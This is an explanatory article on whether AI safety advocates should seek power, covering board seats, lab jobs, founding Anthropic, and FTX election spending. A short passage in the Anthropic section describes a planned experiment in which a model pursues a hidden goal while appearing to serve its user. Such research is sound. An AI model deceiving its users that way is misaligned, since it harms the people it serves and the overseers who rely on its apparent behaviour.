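# Whether AI safety advocates should seek power and influence to reduce risk

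## Who the advocates are and what seeking power means

AI safety advocates are people who work, inside or outside AI companies, to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. They disagree about whether to do this by gaining power over how AI develops. Many of them face this question when a company building advanced AI, a technology they think may kill everyone, offers them a senior job. Accepting might let a careful person influence the company's decisions, but it might also add that person's skill and reputation to a project they fear.

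Paul Christiano accepted such an offer in September 2026. He is a leading researcher in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and he ran alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He mainly meant the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI, after which, he wrote, most people could die. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

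In the same month, by contrast, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a rival company that presents itself as the most safety-minded of the leading developers. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that two researchers still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

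Among people who all think the danger from AI is grave, some have joined a board, some have left their company, and some have stayed in their jobs. Whether someone should take a post depends on what it would let them do and who would hold it otherwise, as well as on how large the risk is.

### The people and a disputed label

Many advocates come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good. EA was a main early source of money and staff for AI safety. Others are rationalists, members of a related community that formed around the web forum LessWrong and an interest in reasoning well. Some advocates are academic researchers. The most famous is Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Another, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the committee that Christiano joined.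 Other advocates work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of such companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Campaign groups such as PauseAI organise protests and lobby for a halt.

These groups overlap so much that outsiders struggle to tell them apart. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, separates "safetyists", who do research and call for regulation, from effective altruists, who mostly fund such work. Some of the guide's examples don't fit this division well. It places Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he co-founded a research institute and, going by a reply to Christiano, has distinguished that movement from the rationalists. It also lists Holden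 Karnofsky, who founded the grant-maker Coefficient Giving but now works at the AI company Anthropic. The guide is more convincing when it treats AI ethics as a separate field. Researchers in that field, such as Timnit Gebru, study harms that AI already does, and some of them consider talk of extinction a distraction.

Advocates disagree more sharply about whether people who build frontier AI and people who want to stop it belong to one community. Max Tegmark, a physicist and campaigner, says in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that they do not. He sees one camp that wants to reach superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every domain) safely and first, and another that does not want a race to it. As evidence, he notes that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but that when he offered the heads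 of all the US frontier companies a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, none signed.

A missing signature is only weak evidence that someone wants to race. One respondent encouraged OpenAI staff to sign if they agreed but would not sign himself. He argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Another had signed in 2023 but objected in 2025 to making the decision depend on public approval. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a rival classification posted soon afterwards, replaces the camps with two lines of work. The first is stopping the race by international agreement, and the second is making the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race cannot be stopped. A person can support both. Under this classification, the problem is the balance between them, because far more money goes to the second.

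Richard Ngo, who worked at Google DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did so much to make AI more capable that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If he is even partly right, a job title with "safety" in it is weak evidence that the work reduces the danger. The label still matters because donors and employers use it to decide whom to support.

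### Four kinds of power

Power is the ability to settle an outcome even when other people disagree. Influence is broader and weaker, and includes persuading people who remain free to ignore the advice. Hinton has a great deal of influence but holds no office that would let him stop a company from training a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 150 million views, but he wrote it while giving up his position as an insider.

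The advocates and their critics often say "power" without specifying which kind they mean, and at least four are in play.

The most obvious kind of power is authority over decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this authority on paper. A reply to Christiano quotes the company's memorandum with the Attorney General of California, under which the committee may demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The nonprofit also appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, though it owns only 26% of the shares. In other replies, readers object that a power to stop releases does not obviously cover training and internal use, where one reader thinks most of the danger lies, and that a company may disregard its own governance. Christiano sits on the company's board only as a nonvoting observer.

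Money is a second kind of power. It pays for research, staff and election campaigns, and others have it too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). The network supports candidates who favour rapid AI development, and it began with more than $100 million from backers including an OpenAI co-founder.

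Access to decision-makers means being able to get a minister or a chief executive to listen. An adviser with access may change a policy without having the authority to change it, but whoever grants access can withdraw it. Ngo writes that during his years at OpenAI, fear of getting on the wrong side of its executives governed many of his actions.

Control of AI belongs to whoever trains the models, holds the files needed to run them, and decides how they should behave. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out the character and conduct of its model, Claude. Few jobs shape the technology more directly. Yet in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith concedes the serious objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving it would do little.

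Gaining one kind of power can mean giving up another. Christiano, an expert on testing, remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. Because he also sits on OpenAI's committee, he will take no part in the center's model evaluations or in its work on any matter concerning OpenAI.

*Seeking* power is harder to define, because motives are hard to see. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, avoids this problem by using the term "structural power-seeking" for a tendency to act in ways that greatly increase one's power, whatever the motive. His examples include raising large sums, recruiting students, preferring job candidates who already worry about AI, and trying to control how AI systems get their values. Carlsmith's job seems to fall under the last of these, however modest his intentions.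 Ngo does not mean the term as an accusation, since nobody gets anything done without some power. He argues that an observer cannot easily tell a sincere advocate from an ambitious one when both do the same things.

Even the advocates cannot always tell what motivates them. A reply to *Plan 1 and Plan 2* lists bad reasons someone might join a company, including wealth and the wish to have some control over the large forces at work. The writer guesses that feeling important and in control motivates people more than money does. This is his impression of his acquaintances, and nobody has measured it, but it explains why a modest salary would not clear someone of the suspicion of joining for bad reasons.

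### Routes, from inside and outside

The inside game means trying to change an institution through a position in it or access to it, while the outside game means putting pressure on it from outside through law, publicity or protest. According to Transformer, most advocates have played the inside game, in company research teams, government offices and think tanks.

A job at a frontier lab is the most common inside route, and it usually brings less power than outsiders might expect. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism, argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies help build dangerous systems faster. Some roles in safety research, security or policy may reduce risk, and they offer access to the strongest models and to the people who run them. 80,000 Hours warns against taking a job mainly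 in the hope of changing the company's culture.

A board seat is nearly the reverse, because it brings formal authority but leaves its holder dependent on staff and executives for information and for carrying out the board's decisions. Founding a company can bring all four kinds of power at once. But the company has to stay near the frontier to set an example for its rivals or to study the most advanced systems, so its founders must keep building the technology they fear.

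Government posts give advocates access, and sometimes authority over all AI companies at once. Advocates can also spend money on elections to influence who holds that authority. Public campaigning needs no one's permission, and its methods range from petitions to the week-long hunger strike that Michael Trazzi held outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Some advocates distrust public campaigning. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argued that a popular movement would confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals and link serious organisations to protesters whom others regard as cranks.

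The outside game, like the inside game, can involve wanting power to be used. Campaigners for a law halting frontier development want a legislature to bind every company in the country, which is more than any safety researcher or board member can do. They do not ask to hold that power themselves.

### Four positions

Anthropic is the best-known proponent of the view that careful people should seek power because others will use it worse. Nolan reports Coxon's hostile summary of what Anthropic's staff believe: that no rival will act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. The argument holds only if somebody would build the technology anyway and Anthropic is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.

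80,000 Hours advises people to seek such positions only within strict limits. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up the development of AI powerful enough to transform society, and to leave if the work turns out to be harmful. Carlsmith set his own limits before he started at Anthropic. He may publish what he likes on AI without the company's approval unless he is writing about his work there, and he will regard losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave.

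PauseAI campaigns from outside the AI companies for a halt to AI development. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its US branch, told Transformer that sorting AI companies into good and bad is a mistake, because all of them are in the same "race to the bottom". Tegmark also favours outside pressure. He wants binding safety standards like those for medicines, which independent experts must approve before companies can sell them.

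The fourth position, which Ngo put forward in 2024, is that advocates should build public legitimacy and broad competence instead of placing allies in power. Power is legitimate in this sense if it was gained fairly, is exercised openly, and can be contested by the people it affects. Advocates would inform the public and design safeguards against concentrated power. They would care more about whether an official can respond sensibly in a crisis than whether that official already fears AI.

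Ngo's case relies on a forecast that more people will worry about AI as it grows more capable, so advocates need not control everything themselves. A later reader of his essay objected that he had underestimated how prominent issues tend to become partisan in American politics. Ngo's tone has since hardened. In September 2026 he predicted that Christiano's appointment would mainly help OpenAI deflect criticism, and he gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared office for safety organisations, in protest at the strategy he associates with Christiano. He now calls for open criticism of the companies more than for patient work on public trust.

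The positions disagree partly about facts, such as whether a halt is feasible, and partly about morality. Ngo thinks the popularity among the advocates of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results, helps explain their interest in power, which is an obvious means to almost any result. Under consequentialism, working for a harmful company is acceptable if the particular job does enough good. Carlsmith accepts that, to a first approximation, employees should expect to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, but he thinks some safety jobs are exceptions. He treats whether taking such a job is permissible as a separate question from whether its results are good. 80,000 Hours rejects the common excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, because the company presumably chose the person it expected to do it best, and because common-sense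 morality gives people a reason not to do harmful work themselves even if it would go ahead without them.

Few advocates fit one position exactly. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and believes a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with current knowledge. He supports a coordinated global halt to building it until researchers understand how to do so safely. He still took a job at Anthropic because he thought that, given the world as it is, he might be able to help most there.

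## 2015 to 2021: the case for taking seats, jobs and a company

Until about 2015, people who feared advanced AI mostly wrote about it. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, warned that someone might build a superintelligent AI before anyone knew how to give it the right goals. They wanted research on that problem to come first. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman describes what happened next as well-intentioned. By his account, some people with a lot of money and no technical expertise believed the warnings and did the one thing they could, which was to pay others to solve the problem.

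Elon Musk was the most important of them. In a magazine profile that Hoffman quotes, Musk tells Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to hide if AI went rogue, and Hassabis answers that the AI would follow them there. According to Hoffman, this convinced Musk that he had to do something about AI itself. DeepMind, which Google had bought, was then the leading lab.

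### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through a lawsuit between the two men and through OpenAI's own posts. Both sides had reasons to be selective about what they released, but the emails predate the quarrel, so they are better evidence of what the founders were thinking than anything either man has said since.

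In June Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. By November the plan was for a board of three insiders and two elected outsiders, with bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

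OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. It said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", encouraged researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents. The founders publicly offered to spread the power of AI while privately planning for a handful of people to judge when spreading it became too dangerous. These aims are compatible only if those people have good judgement and keep their authority.

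Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex is popular among rationalists, objected within a week. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he agreed that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because then nobody can gain too much power by owning the only AI. But if everyone has the technology, he argued, the most careless person in the world will act first, which could be disastrous if AI leaps from roughly human ability to far beyond it (a "hard takeoff"). Someone sent the essay to Musk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing all the science was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed,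 answering "Yup".

Musk later sued, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the nonprofit purpose. A jury rejected the claim in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, and he said he would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman broke their promise.

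### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, distributes much of the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. In March 2017 it recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

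Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) is unusually frank that the case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI, especially the chance to influence its approach to safety, although funding its research would probably do some good too. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was deliberately working towards AI powerful enough to transform society, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met all three criteria. It reasoned that such companies could employ safety researchers and make their field respectable, and would have a say in policy if transformative AI seemed near.

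Open Philanthropy's explanation of the size of its grant to OpenAI includes most of the arguments later made for seeking influence. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect events far more than any group that only studied the risks. It also doubted its ability to plan more than ten years ahead. A working relationship with OpenAI would let it respond to whatever happened, whereas a grant for one line of research would help only if that line mattered. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

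According to the disclosures at the end of the grant page, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the organisations that mattered. That judgment has proved right about OpenAI, but an outsider in 2017 could reasonably have wondered whether Open Philanthropy was influencing OpenAI or the other way round.

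Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The public has had only a vague answer, from Moskovitz, who later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share.

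### The reasoning, step by step

An individual choosing a job could reason much as Open Philanthropy had. 80,000 Hours argued for years that helping to shape AI might be one of the best ways to benefit the long-term future. Its arguments and similar ones from other effective altruists had motivated many career changes and millions of dollars in donations, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute, supported the field's growth but wanted much better analysis before he would urge people to leave other good work for it.

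Advice about joining AI companies was mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects 11 differing answers, from people whose work the organisation respects, on whether someone worried about AI should take a role that advances it. 80,000 Hours used them in writing its 2023 review of such jobs, which listed career capital (skills, reputation and connections that a person can use later) among the main benefits. The organisation revised the review in May 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies, though it still thought some people should.

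The case for taking a post begins with the claim that a few organisations will make the decisive choices about advanced AI, such as whether to release a dangerous model or delay it for more testing. This was a forecast in 2017, and it now looks right, at least for OpenAI, for which newspapers were citing a valuation of $852 billion in May 2026.

The replaceability argument holds that someone will fill the important posts in any case, so if a careful person declines a board seat, it will go to someone else, who may care less. The argument's strength depends on the post. A company will usually fill a vacancy, but Altman's email extends the argument to founding a laboratory, where it is much weaker. Google would have continued its AI research in 2015 whatever Altman did, but nobody else was about to create OpenAI.

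The last step in the argument is that influence is easier to gain early. A young organisation wants money, advice and well-known supporters, and it has seats to offer. Moskovitz recalled that Altman treated the grant as an open invitation, with "no worries if not". Anyone who waits until the danger is obvious to everybody will find investors and governments already there. But early entrants must commit their money and reputation before they can know what the organisation will become. And a seat taken early is useful only if its holder can still use it when the decisive choice arrives, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

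### The sum

The argument can be written as a short formula:

net effect = *p* × (*a* − *b*) − *h*

Here *p* is the chance that whoever holds the post is present at a decisive choice. *a* is the chance that an advocate in the post would change that choice for the better, and *b* is the same chance for the person the company would otherwise hire. *h* is the extra harm the advocate would do by speeding up development, compared with that other person.

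Suppose that changing the choice would avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and take some invented numbers, with *p* at 10%, *a* at 5% and *b* at 1%. The advocate's advantage over the other candidate is 4 percentage points. Multiplying that by *p* gives 0.4 percentage points, so taking the job would prevent a catastrophe 4 times in 1,000.

If the advocate is a talented engineer, their work might also bring powerful AI a little sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. If this raises the chance of catastrophe by 3 in 1,000, taking the job still lowers the overall risk by 1 in 1,000. If it raises the chance by 5 in 1,000, taking the job increases the overall risk by 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows how to measure differences this small, so two reasonable people who agree about everything else can give a friend opposite advice about taking the job.

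The estimate depends heavily on whom the company would otherwise have hired. If it would have hired another advocate who was almost as careful, then *b* might be 4%, and the benefit falls from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The harm shrinks too, since the other advocate would have done much the same work. Someone who defends a job by saying that the company would have found another engineer to build the dangerous system should also ask whether it would have found another person to raise safety concerns. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, companies usually hire whoever they expect to do the job best, so an unusually able recruit can't assume that *h* is zero.

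A job in safety research does not guarantee a low *h* either. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that developers can use even tests for dangerous capabilities as targets to make a model more marketable. They can also use research into how neural networks work internally to make those networks more efficient.

OpenAI's early history suggests a low value for *p*, the chance of being present at a decisive choice. One commenter on Hoffman's post guessed that Musk had founded OpenAI so that he could get in the way once real dangers appeared. But by the end of 2021, Musk, Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Christiano had all left. Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to start a competing company. Other people worried about catastrophe remained, but any estimate of *p* has to include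 the chance of staying long enough.

Under the formula, a large enough benefit can also cancel any harm. Choosing different numbers can't settle whether that makes it morally acceptable to take a harmful job.

### Hoffman's objections

Hoffman criticized the grant within weeks, arguing that OpenAI made things worse whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

If it did, OpenAI's existence made a race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had a comfortable lead, which would have let it stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. A close competitor takes that time away. Each team has more reason to trust itself than its rival, so when one hurries, the other skips some safety work to finish first. OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would also help others catch up, some of them perhaps less careful than either company.

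If OpenAI's research was irrelevant to superintelligence, as Hoffman then thought more likely, it would draw money, talent and attention away from people working on the real problem, including those at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined. The grant also took up much of the time Karnofsky gave to AI safety.

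Hoffman probably bet on the wrong possibility, since OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. That makes his warning about a race the more important half of his argument. The founders' emails, which he couldn't have read in 2017, support that warning. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would lose to it without the best people in the world. The founders were thinking like competitors within weeks of the launch, but the emails don't show that OpenAI or DeepMind took more risks as a result.

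In a companion post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price of the board seat was worrying. Some people had called $30 million cheap, since it was only 3% of the money that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman replied that if the money was too little to matter to the organization, OpenAI must have received something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project.

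His readers pushed back. One, who disclosed a friendship with the person most closely linking the two organisations, objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's endorsement. The reader suggested that OpenAI perhaps valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat so that it could more easily refuse other people. Hoffman answered that he was thinking about newcomers a year later, who would see the main effective altruist funder supporting OpenAI alongside groups like MIRI, hear no criticism from any of them, and conclude that the experts approved.

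Another reader pointed out that the $1 billion for OpenAI had only been pledged, so $30 million might have been a sizeable share of what it could spend. Trial evidence supports this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), Musk, the richest founder, put in $38 million over the first years, so Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly as large as his contribution. But for Hoffman, the grant's size would not justify it, because it would mean that Open Philanthropy had substantially expanded an organisation that he thought was increasing the danger.

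Moskovitz later gave the donors' fullest reply. He put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have run short of money and therefore created its profit-making arm before 2019, when it actually did. He hoped that the grant had slowed things down. He was defending his own spending and relying partly on Karnofsky's recollections, but it is plausible that charitable money delayed the search for investors. It is also possible that, with less money, OpenAI would have had to accept worse terms and grow more slowly.

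None of this answers Hoffman's point about endorsement. Moskovitz remembers Altman being relaxed about the money. If he was, that fits Hoffman's suspicion that Altman wanted something besides cash, but it fits equally well with Moskovitz's explanation that young organisations routinely offer board seats to major funders and like to be on good terms with them.

### A company of their own

In 2021 seven people who had worked at OpenAI, many of them in senior positions, started Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. The founders told Vox in 2023 that they had wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment, so this account of the split comes only from the founders.

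Anthropic's founders chose to build models rather than set up a research institute because the most useful safety experiments need the most advanced systems. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and former physics professor, told Vox that a lack of such experiments severely holds back safety research. In a discussion Vox observed, his colleague Evan Hubinger wanted to make a version of Claude that pursued a hidden goal, saying "paperclip" as often as possible, while appearing to serve its user. He would then apply the standard method of training a model on human preferences and see whether the deception survived. Kaplan thought that simple deception might disappear because it was inefficient. They could not settle the question by theory, and a weak model might have been unable to deceive anyone.

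The argument is a good one for access to frontier models, but it is less clear that it justifies a new company, since researchers can also get that access as employees of an existing one. The founders had already tried that and evidently weren't satisfied. But a company that trains its own frontier models has to keep paying for them. By the summer of 2023 Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, and in a leaked pitch it sought up to $5 billion more from investors for models that might begin to automate large parts of the economy. Vox observed that a safety argument for raising billions of dollars is "more than a little self-serving" when it comes from the people who would be raising them.

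Anthropic also gave outsiders from the safety movement formal power. Its four-person board in 2023 included Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance. A new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would eventually choose three of five directors, and its members would hold no shares in the company. Christiano was one of the first five trustees. Vox noted that the names came disproportionately from the effective altruism movement. Many people in that movement would have found this reassuring, but others could see a small circle of friends and colleagues appointing one another.

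Anthropic's founders can't share the blame for *h* in the formula with others. An engineer who joins the company may be taking a job that another engineer would have filled, but without the founders Anthropic would not exist, and one fewer company would be racing to build powerful AI. For the same reason, the founders can claim credit for the company's benefits. Their departure from OpenAI should also be counted, because it left OpenAI with fewer people who shared their worries.

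### Helping to start the race

In a 2022 essay on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that AI safety proponents had started the best AI companies for safety reasons. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander speculated that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time. OpenAI's creation probably started a race against DeepMind. Anthropic came next and raised $580 million, most of which he believed came from rationalists and effective altruists who liked its promises of safety. He compared this to a world where oil companies and environmentalists belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties.

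Fear of AI almost certainly helped to create these companies, but it was seldom the only motive. Altman wanted to beat Google as well as to avoid disaster, and Alexander admitted that he had never fully worked out what OpenAI's founders were thinking. It is harder to say how much the companies accelerated AI. In November 2015 Musk insisted on announcing a billion dollars in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Large companies were already spending heavily on AI research, and some kind of contest between them was likely. OpenAI and Anthropic joined that contest as well-funded competitors and gave talented people who feared AI a reason to work on making it more powerful.

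Alexander argued that advocates should stay on good terms with the companies even if the charge is true, and his essay is the clearest early case for doing so. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that respond to shaming, which in his view were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about the danger. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. Because government regulation could slow all the American companies at once, he added a third possibility, in which China reaches it in 2048.

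Alexander also thought the alliance had practical benefits. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work and gave them the latest models. They might cooperate on temporary measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. They might even support rules that let only a few large companies do the most advanced research, slowly, which he disliked as a libertarian but was willing to accept. Hostility could turn AI researchers in general against the subject of safety. The replies to Hoffman's 2017 post suggest that the relationship was already bad in places. One commenter described an acquaintance at a top machine-learning group who was more afraid of being murdered by rationalists than of superintelligence. That is one anonymous anecdote, but other commenters agreed that many researchers regarded people worried about superintelligence as cranks.

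The weak point in Alexander's argument is the size of the gap between the careful companies and the careless ones. He stressed that his dates were made up, and granted that if the true choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might allow enough progress on safety to change the answer. The argument also depends on the friendly companies staying careful under pressure, which he doubted they would. He wrote that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its independence, and he thought Anthropic would probably give way eventually too. If he was right, advocates were protecting the companies' lead for the sake of a difference that was already shrinking.

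## 2022: FTX money in elections and its collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an early investor in Anthropic. At the start of 2022 he was one of the richest supporters of effective altruism, and he had begun to spend heavily on its causes and on elections. By the end of the year FTX was bankrupt and he was under indictment for fraud.

### From earning to give to political giving

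Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, met Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2013. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and donating the money. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". Bankman-Fried joined a trading firm, and in 2017 he started his own, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre. Nearly all its first employees were effective altruists, and so were its first backers. One backer, Jaan Tallinn, lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency. The founders planned to give away half the profits.

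Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019, and it made him a multibillionaire. In 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund, which gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months. That was over five times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

The same reasoning led him to politics. A donor who wants the most good per dollar will notice that governments spend far more than charities. The Biden administration had published a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, and Congress had funded almost none of it. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes supporters of one congressional candidate as saying that one determined member might get the plan passed. One supporter argued that even a chance below 1% was worth a great deal, because the plan could save trillions of dollars and millions of lives.

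The candidate's campaign eventually attracted $14 million in spending. If passing the plan was worth $1 trillion, the spending broke even if it had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting the plan passed. Nobody can estimate a new legislator's effect on a bill precisely enough to say whether the true chance was higher or lower, so the argument could justify almost any sum.

### Oregon's sixth district

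The candidate was Carrick Flynn, an Oregonian who had worked on AI policy. He had co-founded GovAI, an AI governance research group, and had written about superintelligent AI with Bostrom. But when he entered the Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth congressional district, his main stated cause was pandemic prevention. Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022) quotes his campaign manager, Avital Balwit, saying that Congress needed people with the expertise to ensure "we never go through another pandemic like this again". The critical essay reports a search for journalists or voters asking Flynn about any of the movement's main concerns, which found none. The race is therefore weak evidence of how voters would treat a candidate who campaigned on the danger from AI.

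Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried funded almost alone, spent $11.3 million on Flynn, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don't always win elections*. A researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, said this was several times the previous record for spending by one group in one House primary. Andrea Salinas, a state representative, still won with about 38% of the vote to Flynn's 19%. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put total spending on Flynn's behalf at more than $1,200 per vote he received.

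People in the district found the money puzzling and then offensive. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that by late April, no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending as Flynn. One of Flynn's opponents, Matt West, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Flynn and Bankman-Fried were illegally coordinating. Flynn's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that the two had never met. Days before the vote, Protect Our Future paid $813,000 for an advertisement against Salinas. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative* (2022) identified it as the group's first attack on any candidate.

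Some of the money was hard to trace at the time. Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC whose mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 supporting Flynn, who is white. It did not have to disclose until after the primary that the money came from Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

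The national party's involvement caused more anger. House Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats to the House, spent $1 million on Flynn, although it did not normally take sides in such primaries. Daily Kos' *A major Democratic group sold out to a crypto billionaire* later revealed that Bankman-Fried had given the group $6 million a few days before that spending. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove a bargain. The group told HuffPost that it backed Flynn because he could win in November.

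Flynn's supporters were disappointed but mostly not discouraged. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a forum post that its author began before election day, says that Flynn came second out of nine despite avoidable handicaps. He had only recently moved back to Oregon, had few local allies and had voted in just 2 of the previous 30 elections. The author advised future candidates to hold local office first, and guessed that over 30% of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they put in the work. The author also argued that outside money does not always make a candidate lose, since more experienced politicians whom Bankman-Fried supported in other states had generally won or were on course to win, though they might have won without his support.

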